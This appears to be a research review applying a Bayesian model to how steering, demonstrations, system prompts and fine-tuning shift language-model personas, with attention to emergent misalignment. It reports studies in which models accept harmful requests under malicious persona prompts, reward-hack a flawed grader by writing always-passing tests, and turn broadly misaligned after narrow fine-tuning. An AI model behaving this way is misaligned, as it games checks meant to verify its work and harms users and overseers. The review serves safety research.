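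In the sentiment task, the model had to label financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative, with the meanings of the labels swapped. It needed many more demonstrations for this than for the personas. The 70-billion-parameter Llama took on a persona after only a few demonstrations, so in this comparison context shifted the larger model more easily.

In all five main datasets, the discount was too weak to protect the model within 128 demonstrations, partly because Bigelow and colleagues picked datasets on which they expected the model to reach nearly 100% within that length. This selection would have excluded any behaviour with a much steeper discount, the case that would matter most to a developer.

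### How much the correlations show

Four parameters summarise 725 averages very well, but a high correlation is fairly easy to get on data like these. The persona's answer is near certain over much of the grid and unlikely in one corner of it, so any formula that puts the boundary in roughly the right place will correlate well. The held-out strengths were also close to those used to fit the formula, and the persona and network stayed the same. Correlation is also unaffected by errors of scale. If every predicted crossover were twice the true one, the correlation for crossover points would still be 1.

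The good fit supports additivity. If steering changed how much the model took from each demonstration, the learning curves at different steering strengths would have different slopes, and one shared value of g could not fit them all. Comparing the formula with a version that lets steering change g would have been a harder test. The S-shape is weaker support, as it was for the curves Arora and colleagues fitted.

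N* is the length at which the persona's answer reaches 50% on average over 100 sequences. With some selections of demonstrations, the answer will reach that point sooner. Someone trying to break a safeguard would look for those selections, so a developer shouldn't treat N* as a safety margin.

The formula fails when steering is very strong. In Llama 3.1 8B, more steering produces more of the persona's behaviour within a limited range, roughly −3 to 3 for the three darker personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilist ones. Well outside that range, the answers move back towards chance, even after many demonstrations. The formula has no term for this effect and would instead predict near certainty.

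Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent beliefs non-linearly, that their recipe for steering vectors may have failed, or that the model may not represent the concept at all. Any of these could be right, but each is compatible with the Bayesian account, so a failure of steering hardly counts against it. They also report that vectors computed from prompts with many demonstrations steered less strongly, at equal length, than vectors computed from a single question. They had expected the opposite and have no explanation yet.

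The formula includes only two concepts, the persona and its complement. *Stories in Space* (2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, tracked several concepts at once and found that steering a model towards sadness also changed its belief in anger. The derivation rules out this effect because it treats the directions of different concepts as independent. If personas overlap in the same way, steering against one trait could move the crossover points of others.

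Kowalyshyn and colleagues applied the formula to a different kind of competition. They gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B random walks over words arranged either as a 4×4 grid or as a ring, and had it predict the next word. The formula fitted clearly better when each structure had its own evidence rate and discount exponent than when the mixture of walks only shifted the prior. Bayes' rule allows different hypotheses to gain evidence at different rates, so this result is consistent with the general account, but it means that a g fitted to one persona may be useless for another.

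They also found that the fitted prior was lower for the grid than for the ring. They interpret this as a penalty for complexity, since describing the grid takes 96 bits and describing the ring takes 64, but two structures are too few to establish that. They also conclude that the network predicts both by inferring the hidden structure and by copying continuations it has already seen. A fitted curve would include both effects in g and d without separating them.

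### From steering to training

These results bear on training only if training acts like steering, and several studies suggest that it often does.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuned models that generalised surprisingly far beyond their training examples. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. In many cases the add-on essentially learned to add one constant steering vector. A steering vector trained from scratch produced the same kind of generalisation.

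Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, measured this more broadly. They trained LoRA add-ons for 18 language models on 26 benchmarks, nine of which tested behaviours such as answering in a given language or persona. They split each add-on's contribution into its average over all inputs and the part that varies with the input. Keeping only the average preserved 86% of the gain on the behaviours. On the traits, the group that includes personas, removing the average left 33% of the gain.

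An add-on with random weights also pushed different inputs in similar directions, so some of this uniformity doesn't come from what the add-on learned. Full fine-tuning moved the activations in a similarly uniform way to LoRA, but Gröger and colleagues couldn't remove the average shift there to see what depended on it. Demonstrations in the prompt relied more on changes that varied with the input, so they seem to produce similar behaviour through a different mechanism. The demonstrations' effect on the log-odds could still add to that of training.

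Shifting the activations by a constant amount doesn't necessarily shift the log-odds by a constant amount, because later layers combine the shift with everything else the input produced. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured log-odds directly. They fine-tuned parts of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, at the layers Bigelow and colleagues had steered, then scaled the resulting weight changes by a multiplier. Their tasks included a psychopathy questionnaire. The log-odds of the trained behaviour rose roughly linearly at small multipliers and flattened out at larger ones. Steering vectors gave curves of similar shape.

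This is about half of the evidence the account needs. Doubling a finished update is not the same as training for twice as long. Xu and colleagues also varied the strength of the update but not the number of demonstrations, so their curves can't show whether training leaves g and d unchanged. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) takes the analogy further by assuming the formula and using it to plan post-training. Steering or a prompt accounts for an unwanted concept in advance so that the reward doesn't reinforce it.

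### The experiment still to be done

To test this directly, experimenters would first fit b, g and d to a model's learning curve for one persona, with no steering. They would then fine-tune copies of the model by graded amounts, some towards the persona and some away from it, on material that shares no questions with the questionnaire. For each copy, they would measure only the probability of the persona's answer with no demonstrations, which gives the new b. They would put this b into the formula with the old g and d and record the predicted N* before running the demonstrations.

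Suppose the original model has b = −6, g = 1 and d = 0.5, and training lowers b to −8. The predicted crossover is then 64 demonstrations. If training also halved g, the crossover would come at 256, and if it instead raised d to 0.6, at about 181. Even noisy data could distinguish outcomes this far apart. Some copies of the model should be fine-tuned on unrelated text to check whether training of any kind changes the response to demonstrations. The test should also keep the system prompt used in training, since *The Persona Hierarchy Model* found that the effect of fine-tuning depends on its context.

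As of late 2026, no published study seems to have done this with a full-sized language model. Li and colleagues came close with small networks that predicted labels. Further training on data without the richer of the two labelling rules cut the networks' implied prior for that rule from 0.25 to about 1 in 25 million, a drop of about 16 nats. The networks then switched to the richer rule seven steps later than an ideal Bayesian with the original prior, but no later than one with the new prior, so the change in the prior alone predicted the delay.

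The test described above would have failed on a second kind of training in the same study, which rewarded the network for the probability it put on the correct label. This training made the log-odds eight to ten times larger but barely changed the implied prior or the timing of the switch. This multiplies b and g in the crossover formula by the same number, so N* stays the same. Someone who measured only b would see it go from −6 to −48 and predict a crossover at 2,304 demonstrations, when the true figure was still 36. The experimenters would therefore also need a few short prompts to check whether g had grown along with b.

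Li and colleagues also gave the labelling task to 14 checkpoints of language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. None of the 126 response curves matched an ideal Bayesian with any prior. After three anomalous labels, the models had shifted their predictions by 9% to 43% of the ideal amount, while a Bayesian with a prior as low as 0.005 would have shifted by more than 80%. These models seemed to lack the richer rule altogether, so the failure may not extend to personas, which are abundant in pretraining text. But the success in small networks can't replace the missing experiment either.

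## System prompts against trained defaults

Because demonstrations accumulate, researchers can use the Bayesian account to estimate how many it takes to outweigh training. A system prompt may be only two or three sentences long, which leaves no learning curve to fit, but it can still take a model from never doing something to doing it most of the time.

### Why a few words count for so much

Under Bayes' rule, a sentence in the prompt is strong evidence for a persona if it is much more likely under that persona than under its rival. "You are a harmful, malicious AI" could work this way even on a base model, because in pretraining text a character introduced as malicious usually goes on to behave badly. "Always reply ACCEPT" doesn't describe a character, so it works only if the persona answering tends to follow instructions, which post-training teaches. An instruction meant to override a trained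 default therefore gets part of its force from the same process that set the default.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, found some of this difference inside the network. They gave Llama models the same tasks as worked examples and as short instructions, then ranked the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how much they helped with the task. The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter models. Vectors built from the instruction heads worked much better in post-trained models than in base models. Davidson and colleagues conclude that learning from examples appears in base models, while following instructions requires post-training. Base models do have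 some of the machinery, though, since instruction vectors taken from post-trained models could steer them too.

If demonstrations and instructions use mostly different components of the model, the evidence rate of demonstrations is a poor guide to the force of an instruction. Training could also change how a model responds to one without affecting the other, as when the Llama models that Dierking and colleagues studied stopped following instructions against their trained default and recovered after brief retraining. Developers train models to follow system prompts, but *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that the models of early 2025 still often failed to follow them, even when nothing else in the conversation conflicted with the prompt.

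*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) measured how far statements in a system prompt shift a model's answers. Each prompt opened with "You abide by the following principles" and listed one or more statements typical of a trait. The model then had to answer whether it would make other statements about the same trait. Averaged over many traits, one statement moved Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers by 22% of the full range towards a trait and by 56% away from it. Part of any such imbalance comes from the starting point, because a model that already scores near the top has little room to rise.

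More statements usually moved the answers further, but the effect leveled off early, and earliest in the more capable models. Miehling and colleagues suggest that these models infer the request from the first few statements and gain little from the rest. But their index is built from probabilities, and a probability near its ceiling levels off even when each statement adds the same amount to the log-odds.

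### When the default holds

Some trained habits are hard to shift even with an explicit instruction. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models with 1,012 questions that ask for things fine-tuning data rarely contains, such as code without comments, advice without bullet points, or a deliberately wrong answer. On the English questions, the best 2025 model, OpenAI's o3 at its high setting, scored 75.66 out of 100, and several well-known models scored under 50.

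The resistance varied a lot with the habit. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 71.95 at leaving out comments and zero at giving wrong answers on purpose. Reasoning helped. The largest Qwen3 model scored 54.22 in the version that writes out its reasoning first and 40.28 in the version that doesn't. Low scores could come from a strong prior against the requested behaviour or from misunderstanding an odd request, and the gain from reasoning fits either explanation.

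In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, then tested it and the original model under a safety prompt and a malicious prompt. The safety prompt, which opposed the fine-tuned model's new default, asked for the single word REFUSE if a request would facilitate harm and ACCEPT otherwise. The malicious prompt told the model that it was a malicious AI and must always reply ACCEPT.

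The table gives their acceptance rates. Its last two columns are invented log-odds that would produce those rates in two different ways.

| Model | System prompt | Harmful requests accepted | Log-odds if training and instruction add | Log-odds if training also halves the force of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.0% | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Original | Safety | 0.0% | −17.0 | −26.1 |
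| Original | Malicious | 76.1% | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 100.0% | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| Fine-tuned | Safety | 26.2% | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Fine-tuned | Malicious | 100.0% | +17.2 | +12.6 |

The additive account reproduces these rates without the persistent default persona that Zhao and colleagues infer from them. In the first column of invented numbers, training adds 16 nats, the malicious prompt adds 9.2, and the safety prompt subtracts 9.

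But this agreement is very little evidence for the additive account. In the second invented column, fine-tuning has halved the force of both instructions, an interaction the additive account rules out, yet the percentages are identical. The log-odds in the two columns differ only where the rate is 0% or 100%. Log-odds of −17 and −26 would both give a rate of zero in any sample of practical size. Even zero acceptances in 1,000 requests would show only that the log-odds are probably below about −5.8.

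An average acceptance rate of 26.2% could mean that the model accepts each request about a quarter of the time, or that it always accepts about a quarter of the requests and always refuses the rest. Under the safety prompt, the model also has to judge whether a request is harmful, so some acceptances may reflect misjudgement rather than a trained willingness to help with harm.

### A measurement that could settle it

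The one-word format makes a better test easy. The network assigns a probability to ACCEPT and to REFUSE before it writes anything, and the logarithm of their ratio is the log-odds, however extreme. The test also needs a neutral system prompt that asks for one of the two words without favouring either, since nothing asks for a one-word reply when there is no system prompt. For each request, additivity then predicts

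fine-tuned with instruction = fine-tuned with neutral prompt + original with instruction − original with neutral prompt

where each term is a log-odds. Any gap between the two sides is an interaction between training and the instruction.

*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) gives this formula for two fine-tuning updates applied to the same network. It compares the combined model's actual next-token probabilities with those the formula predicts, and divides the discrepancy by the distance the combined model has moved from the original. It repeats this over a grid of strengths for each update, from zero to 1.2 times full size, so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary pair of strengths. Replacing one of the updates with a system prompt would test the formula on a prompt combined with training, which the Qwen table can't do.

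Results for prompts combined with other prompts are encouraging. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) measured the log-odds of answer tokens in 16 models. Their prompts placed irrelevant cues, such as a list of animals or a story with typos, before a question with two permitted answers. They modeled the log-odds as a sum, fitting one number for each cue in each position. On held-out prompts, the sum explained a median of about 75% of the variation, with a range of roughly 30% to 99% across models and settings.

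Choosing among paraphrases of a story unrelated to the question moved Qwen3-8B from answering "no" 94% of the time to answering "yes" 99.93% of the time. A hundred sampled replies would hardly be enough to distinguish 99.93% from 99%, yet the two differ by 2.7 nats in log-odds. Because the story was irrelevant, the example also shows that effects can add in log-odds without being evidence in any Bayesian sense.

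*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) likewise found that two changes to a prompt had approximately additive effects on the log-likelihoods of responses. Neither study combined a prompt with fine-tuning.

### Training under one prompt

The main study in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* includes the system prompt during training and tests how far the trained behaviour spreads to other prompts. One of its four behaviours, mentioning goblins, comes from a real case in which OpenAI had rewarded creature metaphors under a nerdy persona and its chatbot began bringing up goblins under other personas.

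The 15 training prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to a string of gibberish, and included amnesiac and homunculus personas. Zhao and colleagues measured each prompt's distance from the default using the untrained model's middle-layer activations, averaged over 10,000 web passages.

Across the 120 fine-tuned models, behaviours trained under more distant prompts tended to spread less. The correlations were 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Their squares suggest that distance accounts for roughly half the variation within a behaviour in Qwen and a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues use distance to judge which prompts will confine a behaviour better, not to predict how far it will spread.

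They then tested which parts of the input the learned behaviour came from. As a fine-tuned model processed a prompt, they replaced its activations at one layer with those of the model before fine-tuning, either over the system prompt or over the few formatting tokens that open every assistant reply. If the behaviour became rarer, the replaced activations had been contributing to it. The system prompt mattered more in models whose behaviour stayed narrow, while the opening tokens mattered more in models whose behaviour spread. For a model trained to exploit test cases under the helpful-assistant prompt, replacing activations over the opening tokens at layer 16 cut the exploit rate from 72% to 46%.

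This is consistent with a shared persona that operates through the tokens common to every conversation. It's also partly to be expected, since a behaviour that appears only under one system prompt must depend on that prompt.

A further experiment trained each model twice, first on one behaviour with no system prompt and then on the same or a different behaviour under a system prompt. The first round made the second round's behaviour spread more widely in every pairing. Narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8 when both rounds trained the goblin behaviour, and from 20.7 to 7.4 when the first round trained goblins and the second trained sycophancy. The first round also moved the other prompts' activations closer to the default.

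The goblin result looks more dramatic than it is, because narrowness is a difference between percentages, which can hide large changes in log-odds, as in the acceptance table. Training only under the second prompt left goblins in 0.4% of replies under other prompts. If they had started at 1 in 10,000, that is a rise of 3.7 nats but only about 0.4 percentage points. When a first round had already brought the rate under other prompts to 46.4%, the second round raised it to 68.0%, which is 21.6 percentage points but only 0.9 nats. The sycophancy result is harder to explain this way, because the first round hadn't taught sycophancy at all.

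### Pinning the default in place

If training affects other contexts by changing the default persona, keeping that persona fixed should prevent the effect. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective for any change in the model's replies when there is no system prompt. Korbak and colleagues' penalty instead limits drift in the replies that training is trying to change.

In supervised fine-tuning under the helpful-assistant prompt, the new penalty worked roughly as intended. Without the penalty, Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of replies under the training prompt and 50.5% under other prompts. With it, the rates were 64.0% and 6.1%.

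They also tried it in reinforcement learning, where Qwen3-4B had to solve programming problems. A flaw in the grader let the model earn full marks by writing its own test function that always passed.

| Training method | Reward hacking under four system prompts | Correct solutions under the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.3–43.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.8–54.7% | 43.3–45.4% |
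| With a penalty on drift under the training prompt | 0% | 38.9–42.0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 23.3–45.1% | 37.8–40.0% |
| With a penalty on drift under the default prompt | 0–0.2% | 42.7–45.1% |

One of the four prompts told the model not to exploit the grader, but after ordinary reinforcement learning the model still exploited it in 53.6% of replies. The penalty on the default prompt removed the exploit and kept nearly all the gain in accuracy. The ordinary penalty also removed the exploit, but mostly by preventing the model from learning much.

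These are averages over three training runs of one small model with one loophole, and the best result does not quite fit the theory behind it. Pinning the default persona should confine reward hacking to the training prompt, as it confined goblins, but the hacking vanished there too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can reinforce an exploit only after the model has stumbled on it, and that the penalty makes this less likely. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns exploration and has little to do with personas.

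### A prior for every prompt

After the penalised training, Llama's log-odds of mentioning a goblin were +0.6 under the training prompt and averaged about −2.7 under the others, so no single value of b describes the model. Developers also deliberately train models to behave differently when a particular trigger appears, and misalignment can be conditional in the same way.

The obvious fix is to let the prior depend on the context, so that each system prompt s has its own log-odds b(s), and training under one prompt shifts the log-odds under others by different amounts. With a hierarchy of personas, the log-odds under any prompt can be modeled as the sum of a shared part, which belongs to the default persona, and a local part specific to that prompt. Suppose that before training these parts are normally distributed with variances V and L. Bayes' rule then splits the shift from training under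 one prompt between them in proportion to their variances, so the fraction V / (V + L) goes to the shared part and carries over to every other prompt.

In this example, V = 1, and L is 0.1 for a prompt close to the default and 9 for a distant one. Training raises the behaviour's log-odds under the training prompt from −6 to +4. If training uses the close prompt, the log-odds under other prompts rise to +3.1, and the behaviour appears there 96% of the time. If it uses the distant prompt, they rise only to −5, and the behaviour appears 0.7% of the time. This reproduces the main finding, and the Bayesian reasoning is valid.

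For 15 prompts, though, this account needs 31 parameters per behaviour where the simple account needed one: 15 starting log-odds, 15 local variances and one shared variance. Distances measured before training could replace most of the variances, but only roughly, given correlations of 0.72 and 0.59.

The hierarchy still gets the two-stage experiment wrong. An ideal Bayesian learns more about the shared part from a first round of training with no system prompt. This shrinks V, so a second round on the same behaviour should spread less. If the second round trains a different behaviour, the first should not affect the spread unless the two behaviours are linked. Zhao and colleagues found wider spread in both cases. A defender can reply that the first round also shrank the local variances, and the activations did move closer together, but the account then needs a separate adjustable quantity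 for nearly every result.

With a single instruction, we can't distinguish a change in the prior from a change in the strength of the evidence, because we observe only their sum. Suppose training raises the log-odds of goblins by 10 nats under the system prompt "You are a homunculus" and doesn't change them under any other prompt. We could say that the prior under that prompt rose by 10 nats, or that the prior stayed the same and the prompt became 10 nats stronger as evidence for goblins. Demonstrations could partly resolve this. An experimenter could put the same demonstrations after each system prompt and compare the learning curves. If the curves differ only in where they start and have the same evidence rate, a context-dependent prior is at least a tidy description. If the evidence rate also changes with the system prompt, even 31 numbers are too few to describe the model's behavior.

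### How firmly the Assistant holds

Both accounts treat the default persona as special, and the Assistant Axis is a way to locate it. Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The direction that separated the roles most had characters like ghosts and bards at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the end with evaluators and consultants. The Assistant Axis is the Assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles.

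How well the trained default holds up against a role prompt depends on the role. In mild roles such as lawyer or debugger, the models usually kept their identity as language models until Lu and colleagues pushed the models' activations away from the Assistant end. Qwen would then claim to be a developer called Alex Carter with over a decade of experience. The models resisted much less when the roles were chosen to get harmful answers. Across 1,100 pairs of persona prompts and harmful questions, they gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Adding a paragraph of role description therefore raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by somewhere between 3.7 and 7.3 nats. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant.

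Steering towards the Assistant end reduced harmful answers, mostly by turning them into harmless advice on the same subject. A gentler version, activation capping, adjusts the activations only when they fall below a level typical of the Assistant. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no measured loss of ability, though Anthropic's summary of the same research puts the reduction at roughly 50%.

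A persona's position on the axis doesn't fully predict its behavior. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn and a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, even though the two are about equally far from the Assistant.

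Lu and colleagues' most troublesome result for the Bayesian account comes from long conversations with simulated users. Coding and writing kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis, while talk about emotional troubles or the model's own nature moved them away. The content of the latest user message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change in position since the previous reply.

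If each message added its evidence to a running total, the content of a message would instead predict the change in position, and the position would depend on everything said so far. The result isn't decisive, because the simulated users were responding to the earlier conversation, so the latest message carries some of that history. The position may also partly reflect the subject of the reply, since a checklist probably looks Assistant-like whoever writes it.

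In one test, a persona prompt made Qwen play a broker of insider information, and it consistently answered unethical questions. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the attempts. A Bayesian reader that expects the speaker to change from time to time would also give older text less weight, so a few ordinary requests could shift it away from the persona in the same way. For such a reader, the danger of a long conversation would come mainly from the user's latest messages.

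## What narrow fine-tuning does to a model's persona

Behaviour trained under one system prompt can spread to other prompts, and behaviour trained on one subject can spread to unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved language model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, an example of emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, and 6% on 48 questions that they fixed in advance.

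In "Emergent Misalignment", fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it broadly misaligned. When the training data presented the code as material for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical in both cases, so the security holes can't be the whole cause.

The persona selection model explains both results as reweighting, meaning that training shifts probability among characters the model already had. A malicious programmer is more likely than a helpful one to hand over insecure code without warning, so each example raises the log-odds of a malicious Assistant, and a malicious Assistant also gives bad answers about politics. A teacher preparing a security course would write the same code, so insecure code written for a course is weak evidence of malice. Nadaf contrasts this with another explanation, in which training adjusts whatever weights help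 produce insecure code, and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour.

The Bayesian account predicts the direction of the persona change but does not easily explain its size. Suppose the prior probability of a malicious Assistant is 1 in 1,000, and a malicious Assistant is ten times as likely as an ordinary one to write each insecure code example. Three examples would make the two about equally probable, and 6,000 would supply almost 14,000 nats of evidence. An ideal Bayesian who believed that one character wrote everything would then be certain of malice, yet the fine-tuned model misbehaved in at most a fifth of its answers. There are two plausible explanations, though neither follows from Bayes' rule. The malicious character may answer most questions normally. Or training may change how the Assistant writes code, and once the model predicts the insecure examples well, little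 training signal remains to change the Assistant's character.

### Inoculation prompting and explaining away

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model shows less of it later, when the instruction is absent. The Bayesian explanation is "explaining away", which means that once one cause accounts for an observation, the observation is weaker evidence for other causes. If the user asked for insecure code, obedience accounts for the model writing it, so the code is weaker evidence of malice.

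The numbers below are invented. The malicious Assistant again starts at 1 in 1,000.

| Training prompt | Malicious Assistant writes insecure code | Ordinary Assistant writes it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of malice after four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% |
| Instruction asks for insecure code | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 0.2% |

Real training sets are much longer than four examples, though. At a ratio of 1.2, the malicious character would catch up by the 38th example. It would stay behind for 6,000 examples only if the two characters wrote insecure code at rates within about 0.1% of each other. If inoculation works on long training sets, then either the ordinary Assistant obeys the instruction almost without exception or the examples don't accumulate as evidence about a single character.

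Nadaf tested the idea by measuring how strongly the first step of training pushed the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. A framing that made the bad behaviour unsurprising reduced the push, and scrambled text of the same length reduced it about a tenth as much. But Nadaf didn't continue this training to the end, and the first step is a poor guide to the finished model. In three published misaligned models, the total weight changes pushed five to seven times less. In the earlier reinforcement learning experiment on Qwen3-4B, inoculation reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it.

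A result in the opposite direction is easier to explain in this framework. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the bad persona during harmful fine-tuning, and broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Steering away makes the bad examples more surprising, so training has to change the model more to fit them, and the extra change remains when the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt ran one seed per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

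The main rival explanation is that an inoculated model learns to behave badly only in certain contexts. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which general tests did not detect emergent misalignment in inoculated models, but it still appeared on prompts resembling the training context. Mixing harmless data into the training data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, had the same result.

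Testing an inoculated model with its instruction restored can't separate the two explanations, because an obedient Assistant would also write insecure code on request. A more useful test is a prompt that looks like the training data but doesn't ask for anything bad. Explaining away predicts good behaviour on such a prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues' result goes against that prediction. A separate prior for each context could accommodate the finding, but the account would then no longer predict which contexts inoculation will make safe.

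### A persona subspace that predates the training

If fine-tuning reweights existing personas, something like the malicious persona should be present in the network beforehand. Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference in each of four domains. The subspaces they span overlapped across domains 657 times as much as random ones would, and about 82% of what they shared lay outside a comparable subspace for writing style.

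Nadaf then intervened on the shared subspace at different points:

| Intervention | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed from the activations throughout training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same rank removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| Subspace removed from the weight updates | 26.6%, against 26.7% without removal |
| Subspace added to the model that had no harmful training, at the strongest usable dose | 45.4% |

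These results are strong evidence for reweighting, because Nadaf fixed the subspace before any misaligned model existed. Adding a random vector of equal length to the untouched model caused no misalignment. The weight-update intervention failed, which suggests that training activates the persona by changing weights elsewhere. However, that experiment trained fewer parts of the network than the activation experiment did, so the two aren't directly comparable.

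Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, whose rate fell from 90% to zero. The intervention may therefore have left the model unable to represent any bad character, which would make it less surprising that none appeared. Removing the subspace from the activations after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. If fine-tuning had only raised the weight of a persona that acts through this subspace, we'd expect removing the subspace to eliminate most of the misalignment. Nadaf leaves open whether the rest acts outside the subspace or the later intervention is weaker.

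The comparison that first suggested a Bayesian reading also failed to reproduce in this model. The first training step on insecure code pushed harder towards misalignment than the first step on the same code framed as educational, by about 7% of the push they had in common. But after 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version. An ordinary chat dataset also pushed harder towards misalignment on that first step than the insecure code did, so most of the movement under fine-tuning is unrelated to the intent of whoever wrote the training data.

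Another test spread the same amount of bad data over four domains instead of one. Someone who gives bad medical advice may just be bad at medicine, but someone who gives bad advice on medicine, finance, sport and code probably doesn't care about the person asking. The log-probability of misaligned answers rose by about 13 nats more than the separate domains could account for, which is roughly a tenth of the total rise. But when a judge scored actual replies, the four-domain model was not reliably worse than the single-domain ones.

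Nadaf took the subspace from a post-trained model, so post-training could have created it. But *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found persona directions in early checkpoints, which makes it more plausible that the subspace originated in pretraining.

### What counts as evidence about the Assistant

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for existing personas. These auxiliary networks break activations down into a few active features, many of which a person can interpret. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared them with copies trained on good advice. Harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It weakened features for refusal and for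 the assistant's identity, as we'd expect if probability had shifted away from the default persona.

Steering a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, while the most harmful fine-tuning reached 35%. Strengthening a Llama feature for claiming to be an assistant cut misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. About a fifth of the hand-picked features could induce misalignment, compared with almost none of the randomly chosen ones. But how much fine-tuning changed a feature didn't predict how well steering it worked, so a large change is poor evidence that a feature matters.

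The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found villains, stories of domination, and sarcastic commentary. They paired the most suitable documents with invented user questions and fine-tuned the models on them. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Fine-tuning on these pairs produced 10.4% misalignment in the model that had reached 4.6%, with under 10% incoherence. Pairs based on random documents produced 4.0% misalignment.

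On a Bayesian reading, the documents are weak evidence about the Assistant because of who wrote them. A fan page about a villain is written by a fan, so it's about equally likely whether or not the Assistant is a villain. A web page in place of a reply is mainly evidence that replies look like web pages, and models trained on the raw documents did often produce web-like text. A harmful answer in the Assistant's own voice is much more direct evidence. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning may bind a persona from pretraining to the assistant role. We can't tell from their experiment whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference. Testing harmful answers written by people would help separate the two.

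Descriptions can work as evidence if they are about the right character. In the Pangolin experiment, for example, the training statements named the assistant whose behaviour they described.

Training data can be evidence of bad character without containing anything harmful. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. With the mathematics data, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. An honest but confused person might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, but hardly anyone could sincerely say that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. The second answer therefore has a higher likelihood ratio in favour of a liar.

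In another experiment, researchers implanted twelve false versions of recent events in models, using two sets of training answers. One set came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. This resembles explaining away, since an honest speaker in the world of the story would make the same claim. Among models trained on the first set, misalignment was closely correlated with how strongly an internal probe still indicated the true fact after training. The correlation was 0.96 for one set of questions when a fact about Pluto was excluded.

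They attribute the misalignment to this inconsistency between what a model states and what it represents as true. A lying persona would show the same inconsistency, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. However, persona vectors (activation directions for traits such as dishonesty) gave similar readings for the two kinds of training data on all eight traits tested. If the persona account is right and training makes a dishonest character more probable, the dishonesty readings should have differed. The vectors may be too crude to detect the difference, but then they can't support the persona account either.

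### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, explain the effect without personas. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the harmful training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful training. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the strength of the relation, because they grouped prompts into bins of up to 20 before correlating and reported the best layer for each combination.

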